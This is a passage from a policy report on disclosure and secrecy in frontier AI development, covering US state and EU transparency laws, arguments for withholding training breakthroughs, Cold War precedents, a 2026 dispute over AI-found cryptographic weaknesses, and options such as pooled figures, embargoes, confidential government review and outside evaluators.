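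SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is the part of the law most relevant to automated research. The summaries could mention how much of a company's research AI does, but the law doesn't require a figure.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows SB 53 closely. Hattingh expects both laws to survive constitutional challenges more easily than AB 2013, because they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and because they exempt trade secrets.

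Hattingh also thinks that exemption is too generous. In his earlier article, on drafts of these laws, he imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, leaving the public unable to judge whether it worked. He proposes that companies should not be allowed to withhold a trade secret if people need it to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should be able to challenge redactions. US rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges, including at the request of members of the public. The final version of SB 53 requires companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

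The European Union's AI Act requires much more detail about training. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical records of the number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training compute, and the training time. The EU's AI Office can request these records, including the exact compute figures that Epoch AI can only estimate, but it must protect any trade secrets in them.

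The public gets far less. Under the EU's template for the data summary, developers report the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". All four Chinese models discussed earlier, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would fall in that band, so a rival could not tell from the band alone that V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and V3 on 14.8 trillion.

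The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on transparency. Both companies must still follow the Act if they offer models in Europe.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish scaling laws, how it splits compute between training stages, or how much of its research is done by AI. IFP, which opposes mandating these disclosures, is asking companies to go well beyond what the law requires.

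### Reporting to the US government

The United States came closest to a national reporting rule under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2024 the department used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government obtain information from industry, to demand reports that included safety test results.

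In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planning in the next six months. The reports would also have covered very large computing clusters, the protection of models' weights, and the results of safety tests. They would have gone to the government in confidence. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

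Villasenor told Congress four months later that such reports would have helped spies. He said a government database showing where the largest computing clusters are and how companies protect their weights would "immediately have become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers". He argued that the hackers would probably have succeeded and could then have used the details to break into the companies themselves. He cited an earlier breach of US government computers that exposed the records of 21.5 million people.

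Storing companies' secrets in a central database creates the risk that a single breach will expose them all. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing a sensitive file to hackers in a given year. The chance of losing all five files is 1 in 100,000. If the government also keeps copies in a database with a 5% chance of a breach, the chance of losing all five rises to about 5%. A government could therefore store the files more securely than any of the companies and still make losing all of them far more likely.

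Helen Toner of CSET said at the same hearing that the government has a critical interest in both protecting the companies' secrets and understanding what they are building, and that it can pursue both at once. The AI Act's rules for technical records are one possible way to do this. The company keeps the records and hands them over on request, so officials do not need a standing collection of every developer's secrets.

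Villasenor's warning also applies much more to security details and exact training recipes than to general scaling laws. Details of a company's defences can help a thief get in, and an exact recipe is worth stealing. A general scaling law is not useful to a thief in either way, and it is no longer secret once a company has published it. His argument supports caution about confidential reporting but gives little reason to keep industry-level metrics from the public.

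Villasenor was also concerned about foreign governments. American companies have to follow other countries' rules too, and UCLA Luskin's *Villasenor Testifies Before U.S. Congress on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that regulators there "will have little incentive" to protect an American advantage. The EU requires more disclosure about training than any American law does, but it keeps most of what it collects confidential, so a breach of those records would worry him more than the public summaries.

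Villasenor wants the US government to promise expressly to keep a trade secret confidential when a company must hand it over. That would reassure companies, but after *Monsanto*, the government might have to compensate the company before releasing the information, even if officials later decided that the public needed it. Musser therefore advises lawmakers who may want to publish such information later not to promise secrecy.

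## When a breakthrough should be withheld

IFP devotes one sentence of its fourth premise to this exception. It says some information about cutting-edge breakthroughs will be crucial to American interests, "particularly where non-US companies lack comparable knowledge", and may be less suited to publication. IFP doesn't say how large a breakthrough has to be, how anyone would find out what foreign companies don't know, or how long the secrecy should last. Depending on the answers, the exception could cover one finding a year or most of what a frontier developer learns.

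### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing the weights of GPT-4 would do China little good. He worried much more about "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind future models, because companies were already developing them and protecting them poorly.

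Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods make training about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) more efficient each year, with further gains on top. At that rate, a rival two years behind in methods would need ten times as much compute to match the leader, and a rival four years behind would need a hundred times as much. He expected American companies to get years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he valued those secrets as equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips had raised Chinese companies' computing costs only about threefold.

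His other argument doesn't depend on efficiency. He expected developers to run out of text to train on, after which more compute would no longer produce better models. The next advance would have to come from a new approach, such as reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and a country without it could not make further progress however many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner also believed that companies could keep these secrets. Only a few dozen people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He accepted that strict security might slow research by 10%, but thought keeping a lead was worth the delay. He also thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would not.

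He was right about where the next gains would come from. OpenAI announced o1 three months later, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since.

Aschenbrenner's forecast about China looks weaker. He warned that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, and thought this was probably how China would stay competitive. China has stayed competitive, at roughly six to eight months behind on demanding work, but some of the knowledge he wanted to keep from China was developed there. In February 2024, four months before his essays came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used to train R1. Meta's researchers later built their best recipe partly from methods that the Chinese company MiniMax had published.

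He predicted a long lead only if the secrets were kept, so the short lead doesn't prove him wrong. Someone who believes Chinese spies have taken everything would also expect a short lead. Chinese developers' papers on their own experiments are evidence against theft as the main explanation, but they can't show that no theft took place.

His claim that methods would matter more than much larger clusters has little support so far. In the MIT study of 809 models, compute contributed far more than methods to progress at the frontier up to early 2025, although the study left out reasoning models, which are the kind of advance he had in mind. At his rate of improvement, an eight-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 2.2 times as much compute. At the tenfold yearly rate that IFP thinks possible today, it is equivalent to 4.6 times as much. Both figures are probably too high, because eight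 months is the whole American lead and much of that comes from chips. The American advantage in compute is larger, at about tenfold. Methods are valuable enough for a government to care about some of them, but there is no good evidence that they are worth more than the chips.

### Five conditions for withholding

Aschenbrenner wrote about methods in general. Withholding a particular finding makes sense only if five things are true of it:

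1. *Rivals lack it.* If they have it already, secrecy keeps it only from the public.
2. *The gain is large.* Small gains are rarely worth the cost of secrecy, though a long list of them can add up.
3. *Rivals could use it.* They need the chips, data and staff to benefit.
4. *The secret can last.* It has to hold long enough to affect what rivals do.
5. *The public loses little.* Governments and outside researchers can still judge the pace and risks of AI without it.

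The first four factors multiply. If the chances that rivals lack the finding, that they could use it, and that the secret would hold are each 50%, secrecy protects on average only an eighth of the gain.

The second condition also conflicts with the others. A method that gives a large gain attracts more spies, and probably more researchers looking for the same thing, so it is less likely to stay secret. It also matters more to the public, because a government preparing for rapid progress needs to know about the largest gains first. A company can partly resolve this conflict by disclosing the size of the gain and withholding the procedure, since a government can plan for a doubling of efficiency without knowing how to produce one.

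How long a secret lasts depends on whether it must be kept from every rival or only from most of them. Suppose five rivals are working on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any quarter. After a year, each rival has a 66% chance of still not having solved it, but the chance that all five have failed is only 12%. Most of the rivals would still lack the answer, unless one that found it published it. Chinese developers, who publish a lot, might well do so.

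### How Cold War officials drew the line

The United States faced a similar question in the early 1980s, when officials feared that open research at American universities was helping the Soviet military. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended no restrictions on any area of university research unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

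- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

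The panel examined cases in which the United States had lost important technology, and nobody could show it one that had resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. The panel was more concerned about know-how, particularly the "recipe", the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. IFP draws a very similar distinction between general metrics and training methods.

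Two of the panel's observations fit AI less well. It thought Soviet weapons designers were conservative and would be slow to adopt new science, whereas DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. The panel also thought people rarely pass on know-how in writing or in a short conversation, and usually have to work together for a long time. Aschenbrenner, however, believed a short conversation could give away many AI secrets. Each is right about some findings. A researcher could explain the Chinchilla rule in a minute, but would probably need a great deal of documentation and code to explain how to keep thousands of chips running through a long reinforcement learning run. Companies will therefore have the most trouble keeping their simplest ideas secret, and some of those are among the most valuable.

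Methods for RLVR easily meet the first of the panel's criteria and probably meet the second. Whether they meet the third depends on the method. Many fail the fourth because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish comparable work.

The National Academies panel also considered how secrecy harms the country that practises it. Open review catches errors and mistaken directions, and lets people in one field use the results of another. The panel gave the example of the transistor. Researchers freely shared what they knew about it in the early 1950s, and the panel believed that this had led to American superiority in electronics and computers. It called this approach "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security through secrecy.

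The argument applies only partly to AI companies. They already withhold most of their methods from one another, and this secrecy has harmed American research more than a rule against publishing breakthroughs would. Such a rule would therefore do less harm to American research now than it would have done to universities in 1982.

The panel suggested a lighter arrangement for the few cases that met all four criteria but did not justify classification. A government-funded researcher would send a paper to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish, and the government would have to record every restriction it imposed.

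President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), said that the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the agency had to classify the work, and it had to make that decision before awarding the grant. Unclassified fundamental research was to face no restrictions except those in other laws. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003) describes classification as the established federal way to limit the spread of fundamental research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time of the directive, warned that the directive's wording and the memo sent with it to Cabinet officers contained a loophole.

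NSDD-189 doesn't protect or restrict what frontier developers learn about training, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, whose results companies ordinarily keep secret. Its main practical idea is to decide on secrecy before the work begins. That would also be hard to apply to a breakthrough, because nobody knows in advance which experiment will produce one. A company could still decide beforehand which kinds of results it will publish. That would at least prevent it from inventing a reason to withhold an embarrassing result.

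A third test, *foreign availability*, comes from export control. Under US regulations, an item is available abroad if a country can actually obtain it from a non-US source, in comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. A finding of foreign availability can lead the government to lift the control. The test resembles the panel's fourth criterion, but the regulations also specify the proof required.

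The quality of knowledge matters much more than the quantity, since one published paper can supply the whole world. If a Chinese company has published a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and an American company has a version that improves it by a factor of 2, the American version is only 11% more efficient, so withholding it would protect little.

The three tests cover the five conditions unevenly:

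| Condition | Corson panel | NSDD-189 | Foreign availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals lack it | The US is the only source, or other sources are secure | No test | No comparable foreign source |
| The gain is large | Significant near-term military advantage | National security "requires control" | No test |
| Rivals could use it | Short path to application | No test | No test |
| The secret can last | Partly, through the only-source criterion | No test | Control is pointless if others can supply the item |
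| The public loses little | Openness is the default | Openness is the default | No test |

None of them addresses what citizens need to know to oversee the technology. In 1982 the public did not need unpublished details of chip manufacturing to judge whether the Soviet threat was real, but unpublished details of AI research are now some of the best evidence of how much time governments have to prepare.

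### The graphite measurements of 1940

Advocates of secrecy often cite the physicist Enrico Fermi's decision not to publish his measurements of graphite. The nuclear reactor he was planning needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator had to absorb very few neutrons. In the autumn of 1940, Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, was good enough. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, because he found secrecy in physics absurd, but he eventually agreed.

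Early in 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons for use in a reactor. German researchers had no American figure to compare with his, and their project settled on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that this mistake "ultimately doomed" the German effort.

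Historians have reasons to doubt that withholding Fermi's number mattered so much. The usual explanation for Bothe's result is that his graphite was impure. Boron absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon does, so five boron atoms in every million double the absorption. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that sufficiently pure graphite would work and told the army's weapons office. The historian Mark Walker has argued that officials stayed with heavy water mainly because purifying enough graphite looked more expensive than getting heavy water from Norway. In 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. Germany would probably not have built a bomb in time even with Fermi's number.

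The decision was still good, given what Fermi and Szilard knew. It met all five conditions. Germany lacked the correct figure, the figure was important, German physicists could have used it immediately, the secret only had to last until they chose a moderator, and the public had no use for it in wartime.

Fermi, however, withheld a measured property of carbon, which is the same in every laboratory, rather than a design or a recipe. It would have counted as an industry-level metric if the term had existed, because any competent team could have measured it and the result revealed nothing about American plans. The best-known success for secrecy therefore involved the kind of information that IFP considers safe to publish. It was worth withholding because one rival was about to get it wrong. Leading AI developers can still differ on such questions, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do about how much compute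 to use for reinforcement learning.

Withholding research can also alert rivals that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He took this as a sign of secret work on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

### A method that doubles efficiency

Suppose an American developer finds a training method that halves the compute needed for any given result. By the estimates earlier in this report, learning the method would save a rival two to four months, if the rival doesn't already have it and can make full use of it. That is a large part of an eight-month lead, so the second condition for withholding is met.

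The third depends on the scale at which the method works, which the American company can often estimate from its own smaller experiments.

The fourth is the least certain. The company has to use the method to benefit from it, so its engineers will know it, and some of them will eventually leave. Five years of secrecy is unrealistic, but six months may be long enough for the company to train its next model.

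The public loses little if the company keeps the procedure to itself but reports that efficiency doubled. Moonshot did roughly this when it gave a single figure for the overall efficiency of Kimi K3, although it also published many of its methods. Reporting the size of the gain tells rivals that it is possible, so a company might reasonably wait a few months before reporting it. Hiding the gain for good would be much harder to justify, because a government that sees only the growth in compute would underestimate how fast AI is improving.

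Withholding the method for a limited time is therefore reasonable. The secrecy should end once a rival publishes something comparable, as it would under the foreign-availability rule.

### A negative result that saves rivals a year

Now suppose the same company spends a year on a promising approach and finds that it fails at scale. Publishing this result would save a rival the full year only if the rival would have devoted all its compute to the approach. A rival that would have devoted a tenth of its compute can use that tenth elsewhere, which makes its effective compute 1.11 times as large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain equals about half a month of growth.

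The value of a negative result depends more on what each rival is planning than the value of a new method does. Negative results especially help companies with few chips, because wasting chips sets those companies back the most.

Negative results are easier to keep secret. A successful method shows up in a better product, whereas a failure leaves no trace outside the company, and researchers seldom write papers about failures. But secrecy has a drawback that the company may not notice. An experiment can fail because of a bug or a bad setting. Bothe's measurement was this kind of false negative, and nobody outside could correct it. If an American company wrongly gives up on a good method, it needs outsiders to point out the error, and they can do that only if they know about the failure.

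DeepSeek's R1 paper described two failed methods. Competitors could save effort by avoiding both, or try to show DeepSeek had made a mistake.

Publishing a negative result also saves effort for other American companies and university researchers, and if the failed approach was meant to make models safer, the public has a strong interest in knowing that it doesn't work. A company has a good case for withholding the result only when a foreign rival has visibly committed most of its resources to the same approach. Otherwise, secrecy would protect much less than the year in the example.

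### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The third case, which is real, concerns a discovery made with AI rather than information about how to train AI. It therefore tests the general idea of withholding a breakthrough more than it tests IFP's premise.

AI companies have published some of their work on breaking codes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in remarks reprinted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could not be better. His reason was that the world was choosing its *post-quantum* cryptography, new methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could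 test them before everyone came to depend on them.

Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

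The NSA made part of the secret public on 2 December. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reprints its warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency did not name the affected systems, but it told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Eight technology companies backed the advice, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk. These two families of methods protect much of the internet.

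The partial disclosure caused much confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) adds that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Anthropic had published separate research on post-quantum methods two days before the NSA's warning, and the two were easy to confuse.

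In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

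Keeping the attack itself secret meets most of the five conditions. An attack on widely used encryption could do enormous harm, and foreign intelligence services could certainly use it. The NSA notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The public loses little by not seeing the mathematics, because the remedy doesn't depend on it. But not knowing which systems were affected made it harder for organisations with limited staff to decide what to replace first.

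The first condition is doubtful. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could probably do the same. The companies acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They may have withheld the timelines because a rival that knew how long the search took, and roughly what kind of model was used, could estimate how long its own search would take.

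Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts this kind of secrecy but opposes slowing the research itself. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in research would leave defenders ignorant of what their adversaries might find. The article discloses that her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on this. The joint statement cites her in support.

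By 1982, cryptographers had a voluntary arrangement for controlling the publication of sensitive research. Corson's panel looked at it and thought it unlikely to suit other fields, though worth considering if the right preconditions existed.

Some lessons carry over to AI training. In any field, when two companies independently make the same discovery, that is good evidence that a third can too. A company can also reveal that a finding exists, and what people should do about it, while keeping the method private. If it reveals too little, people will guess at the rest, often wrongly.

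The main difference is that a weakness in encryption can be fixed. Once everyone has moved to new encryption, the secret helps an attacker only to read old messages, and the companies can publish it. A training method stays useful to rivals until something better replaces it. The harm is also different. A criminal who can break encryption is dangerous however far behind he is in AI, so the companies have to keep the weakness from almost everyone. Premise 4 concerns only the loss of a national lead, so the only reason it gives to keep a training method from a university in Ohio is that China might read what the university publishes.

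### Finding out what rivals lack

The exception in IFP's premise applies above all when non-US companies lack comparable knowledge, which an American company cannot reliably establish. A published Chinese paper can prove that a rival has a method, but the absence of a paper is only weak evidence that no rival has it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese rival has a method, and a 40% chance that a rival with the method would publish it within six months. After six months with no publication, the company's estimate should fall only to about 38%.

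A lab can't find out whether a rival has made the same breakthrough by asking, because a question specific enough to be useful would reveal the secret. If OpenAI asked Moonshot whether it had found a way to predict the results of reinforcement learning from the first hour of training, Moonshot would learn that OpenAI thought this worth asking. A vague question would avoid revealing the secret, but the answer would be useless.

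IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect information on the executives, research leaders and computer systems of Chinese AI companies, mainly to warn the government of dangerous developments. The same information could show whether a Chinese developer already has a method, without anyone having to ask. But an analyst would have to know the American method to recognise the Chinese one, so the American company would first have to share its secret with the government.

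Companies are likely to overestimate how far ahead they are. They know their own unpublished work but see only what rivals release, so several companies can make the same finding and each believe that no one else has. The December discoveries were a case of this, though the government was able to notice the duplication because it heard from both companies.

Even a correct judgment about rivals may soon be out of date. IFP itself doubts that policy can durably control access to algorithms, and thinks restricting the leading American models reduces risk only temporarily. In August 2026 it estimated that Chinese organisations would have wide access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Its plan for extending the American lead reflects these doubts. The seven recommendations cover chipmaking equipment, chip controls, distillation, chip sales, the security of model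 weights, electricity and data centres, but none is about keeping training methods secret. Elsewhere in the report, however, IFP asks intelligence agencies to help companies protect their research from spies.

This weakens premise 4 but doesn't refute it, because a secret that lasts six months can still be worth having, as long as nobody plans on it lasting much longer.

Automated research could let a company withhold most of its recent findings under IFP's exception. Suppose a company makes ten important findings a year and rivals take six months to match each one. At any time, it has about five that nobody else has. If AI lets it make 100 a year and rivals still take six months, it has about 50. If rivals also speed up tenfold, they match each finding in under three weeks and the number falls back to about five. The exception grows only when one company pulls ahead of the others, which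 is also when the public would most want to know what is happening inside it.

Premises 3 and 4 then conflict. IFP says the public has an extraordinary interest in knowing how a company uses AI to speed up its research, but a much better way of doing this would also be a breakthrough that foreign companies lack. IFP doesn't say which premise should prevail. Anthropic faced a version of this choice when it redacted METR's report. It mostly chose secrecy, but it published METR's estimate that progress had doubled.

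To keep the exception from growing, a company could state publicly, for each thing it withholds, the general kind of information, which of the five conditions it thinks are met, and when it will review the decision. Corson's panel wanted the government to keep a similar record. In some cases even the description would reveal too much, but a company that says this about everything is no longer applying the conditions. A sensible time for the first review would be after eight months, which is IFP's estimate of the American lead. By then the leading Chinese developers should have caught up with the company's earlier models, and anything they have published may show whether they found the same method.

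## Who should see sensitive information

A company that decides not to publish a finding can still share it privately. Sixteen AI companies accepted this principle in 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to tell the public how they manage risks, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments.

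Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tries to work out who should receive which information before a large training run begins. He covers eight kinds, including the new model's expected dates, training compute, data and capability. For the commercially sensitive kinds, he mostly concludes that someone must weigh the benefits of sharing against the drawbacks. If a company published its training dates, for example, schools and job centres could prepare for the new model, but competitors could also time their releases to beat it.

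He is more definite about information that could help an attacker. A company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell only its government what protection it has. This doesn't settle harder cases such as planned training compute, which both regulators and rivals want to know.

### Pooled figures

In a pooled disclosure, several companies give their figures to a collector, who publishes only the average, total or range. Everyone learns something about the industry, and outsiders can't tell which company supplied which figure.

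The companies don't even have to trust the collector, because they can use a standard cryptographic technique called *secret sharing*. Suppose AI leads 20%, 30% and 40% of the research at three companies. The first company splits its 20 into three random numbers that add up to 20, such as 57, −12 and −25. It keeps one and gives one to each of the other companies, and they do the same with their own figures. Each company then announces the sum of the three numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 90, so the average is 30%, and no company has shown its figure to anyone.

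Secret sharing can't stop a company from entering a false number or from subtracting its own figure to work out the average of the others.

The main problem with pooling companies' figures is that an average hides outliers. Suppose AI has made research 1.2 times as fast at four companies and 4 times as fast at a fifth. The average is 1.76, which could reassure a government that ought to be worried about the fifth company. Publishing the highest figure as well would fix this, but the other four companies would then learn that a fourfold speed-up is possible.

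Competition law is another reason to use a neutral collector. Belfield notes that companies may get into legal trouble if they privately exchange sensitive information with selected competitors, and that going through a third party or a government reduces this risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) already encourages its members to share information about specific risks and to brief governments voluntarily on new capabilities. Collecting figures on the pace of research would be a natural extension of that work.

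### Delayed publication

A company can also publish everything, but later. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule that year, putting a six-month embargo on certain papers and making researchers get several approvals before publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

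Delaying publication mostly postpones the loss of a lead. Suppose DeepMind finds a method that doubles efficiency, and a rival has a 10% chance of finding it independently in any quarter. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, publishing immediately would save the rival 3.6 months. After six months there is a 19% chance that the rival already has the method, so publishing then would still save it 2.9 months on average. The delay is worthwhile only if DeepMind can use those six months, for instance to train and release its next model.

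The public gets the information late, and this delay matters more when progress is fast. If the pace of improvement has doubled, a six-month-old figure is as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

The biggest danger is that a paper never comes out, because a researcher can wait indefinitely for approval, whereas an embargo has an end date. In *career update*, Carlini explained that he was leaving DeepMind, where he had worked on security and privacy, because getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. He also wanted scientific papers to be free of publicity language and legalistic hedging. The 2025 rules can't explain all of this, since the problems he described began earlier. But rules written to protect commercial methods can easily slow security research too, and that is where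 outsiders most need to hear about problems.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI for scientists, so she has an interest in open research.

### Confidential reports to government

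If a company reports only to its government, officials can act on the information and rivals learn nothing unless someone leaks or steals it. Belfield notes that a government given a model's training time, compute, data and expected capability can notice when one of them looks wrong, because the four should roughly fit known scaling laws. This check will become less reliable as RLVR accounts for more of what models can do, unless the government also has a good scaling law for RLVR.

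The main problem is that the public has to trust the officials. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the NSA to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The review covers finished models, especially their ability to hack, and not how companies train them, but a review of training would have much the same problems.

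Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classified the tests and the threshold for review, but not the framework that explains how the review works. The White House still decided not to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on White House meetings revealed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, a source summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

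De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes the most useful criticism because she accepts that the government should review models and keep some technical details secret. She argues that it can do both and still publish the rules. For decades, US export controls have stated publicly how strong encryption has to be before they apply, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants to know five things about the new framework:

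- which models it covers
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- who gets early access to the models
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what the government will tell the public

About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. She also suggests publishing yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Releasing any of this seems unlikely to help a Chinese company train a better model.

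De Mooy mentions reports that, soon after the order, the administration told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments. If it did, there were exceptions, because CAISI and its British counterpart later published their results on Kimi K3.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already work with classified material and don't depend on developers' money.

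Secret rules can also affect which companies lead. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the AI review framework. Smaller developers and those that release their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. Stan (2026) makes the same point in her title, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. But Nolan notes that the framework could instead help developers of open models, who avoid the review and may find it easier to catch up.

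Companies may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. De Mooy notes that over the summer the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

A Semafor columnist thinks the secrecy hides very little because the government doesn't yet have much of a system. If so, publishing the details would be embarrassing but harmless.

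People outside the meetings still can't find out what the framework says. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing to get it under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. One exemption it cited for the framework covers classified information, so the government now treats at least part of the document as classified, though the order didn't require this.

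### Evaluators who mark their redactions

An outside evaluator can study a company's private information, publish conclusions, and explain how much the omitted evidence matters. This tells the public more than a confidential report would, while revealing less to rivals than full publication.

METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its best internal model and to private information about how it used AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report about all four. The companies could redact or anonymise their own information, but they had no right to approve the public report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

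METR says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". A company could leave without any announcement until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

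These compromises all arise because METR needs the companies' cooperation to do its work, and this dependence is the main failure of the arrangement. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the evaluator and to the public. Two easy improvements would be to list every redaction by type and to report how many companies withdrew.

Avoiding comparisons between companies lets the public learn about a danger without rivals learning who is ahead. But the omission would be serious if one company were moving much faster than the rest.

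### Exchange between rival governments

Governments can also tell each other what their companies are doing, so that each side knows more about the other's progress even if the public in both countries learns nothing. But a government may lie, or may pass what it learns to its own companies. The United States may even have made some exchanges harder, because the secret framework might stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists whether it does as something nobody outside knows.

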